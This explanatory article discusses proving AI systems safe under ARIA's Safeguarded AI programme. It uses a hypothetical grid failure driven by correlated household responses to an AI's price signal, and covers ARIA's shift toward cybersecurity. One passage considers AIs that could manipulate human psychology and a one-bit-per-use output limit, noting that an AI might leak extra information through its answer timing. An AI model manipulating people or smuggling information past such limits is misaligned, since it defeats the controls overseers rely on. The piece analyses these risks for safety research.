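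Ammann expects AI assistants to help people write models, for instance by suggesting cases they have missed, while human experts continue to check the result. Such an assistant might well have suggested batteries, but it could not show that its list of possible reactions was complete.

Dickson argues that proving a drone cannot cause harm would be worth a lot of money, so if such proofs were remotely practical, we should already have several. This argument was stronger when proofs took years of expert work. AI has greatly reduced that work, but Dickson also argues that many of the greatest difficulties lie in the modelling and specification, which come before the proof.

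The disagreement is sharpest over psychology. The systems that Ammann's article aims to cover include AIs that might be able to model and exploit human psychology. One reader asked how anybody would construct a sound overapproximation of that. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than N bits can manipulate a person, then letting the AI convey at most one bit per use and allowing no more than N uses. Ammann had already described a way to limit the AI to one bit, which is to ask it only questions with a single provably correct answer, so that it can only give that answer or decline.

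The reader who proposed the limit admitted that nobody knows a safe value for N, that it probably depends on how quickly the bits arrive, and that an AI might convey extra information by varying how long it takes to answer. The limit also would not have prevented the grid's failure. The grid's AI conveyed about one bit an evening, by cutting the price or leaving it alone. The grid failed because 15,000 households acted on that signal at once, not because any of them were manipulated.

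### When many people react together

Ammann concedes that her approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers makes those actions predictable in aggregate. She considers electrical grids and supply chains a good fit.

The law works well when people act independently. Suppose each of n households has a probability p of running an appliance at a given moment, and c is the correlation between any two households. The number of appliances running then has a standard deviation of

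√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)c))

When the grid's 15,000 households spread their appliances over four hours, p is a quarter and the average total is 7.5 MW. If c is zero, the standard deviation is about 0.1 MW, so the operator can predict the total accurately without knowing anything about any particular household. If c is 0.01, the standard deviation rises to 1.3 MW. Adding households then no longer makes the total much easier to predict, because the shared part of the variation grows in proportion to the total. If everyone follows the same signal, c is 1 and the appliances add either 30 MW or nothing.

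Such correlations are common when people respond to an AI, because the same price, forecast or announcement often reaches them all at once. The law also assumes that p stays the same. The operator can use it to work out how closely the total will match its average under the old policy, but not to predict the average under a new one.

The operator can restore some independence herself by randomly assigning each of the 15,000 households one of four hours as its cheap hour. Even if they all set timers, the total in each hour stays close to that average. The law of large numbers is reliable here because the operator supplied the randomness instead of assuming that households would behave randomly.

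### ARIA's change of course

ARIA originally wanted its programme to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified "gatekeeper". On 28 November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that ARIA was dropping its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work, because general AI models had improved faster than David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had expected. ARIA moved the £18 million for that team into a broader set of tools for modelling and proof.

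Ammann's £59 million programme later cancelled a planned round of funding for physical applications such as energy, although existing projects will finish. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead. ARIA says that the need is urgent and that results come faster in information technology. The change postpones the problem of modelling people, but ARIA's reasons do not imply that the problem is too hard.

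Cybersecurity suits overapproximation unusually well. Attackers react to a defence, but a model can include any message they might send, and a proof about the software may still be useful. Ammann's plan of May 2026 cites an American military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. A proof about the software would not cover an attacker tricking an employee into revealing a password.

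The plan also calls for specifications that compare an AI's effects with what would happen if it did nothing. People's reactions complicate this comparison. On the evening after the newspaper's report, demand reaches 110 MW whether or not the AI cuts the price, so the cut seems harmless compared with doing nothing that evening. The comparison therefore has to start before the first price cut.

For fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, the plan may include only consistency checks. Its goal there is "not certified autonomy" but models that people can audit and use in decisions. Verifiers might confirm, for example, that an epidemic model's hospital admissions agree with its infections, or that two parts of an economic model assume the same interest rate. This would catch mistakes, especially in large models built by several teams. It would not have caught the mistake in the grid's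 first model, because the assumption that a price cut adds 10 MW was consistent with the rest of the model.
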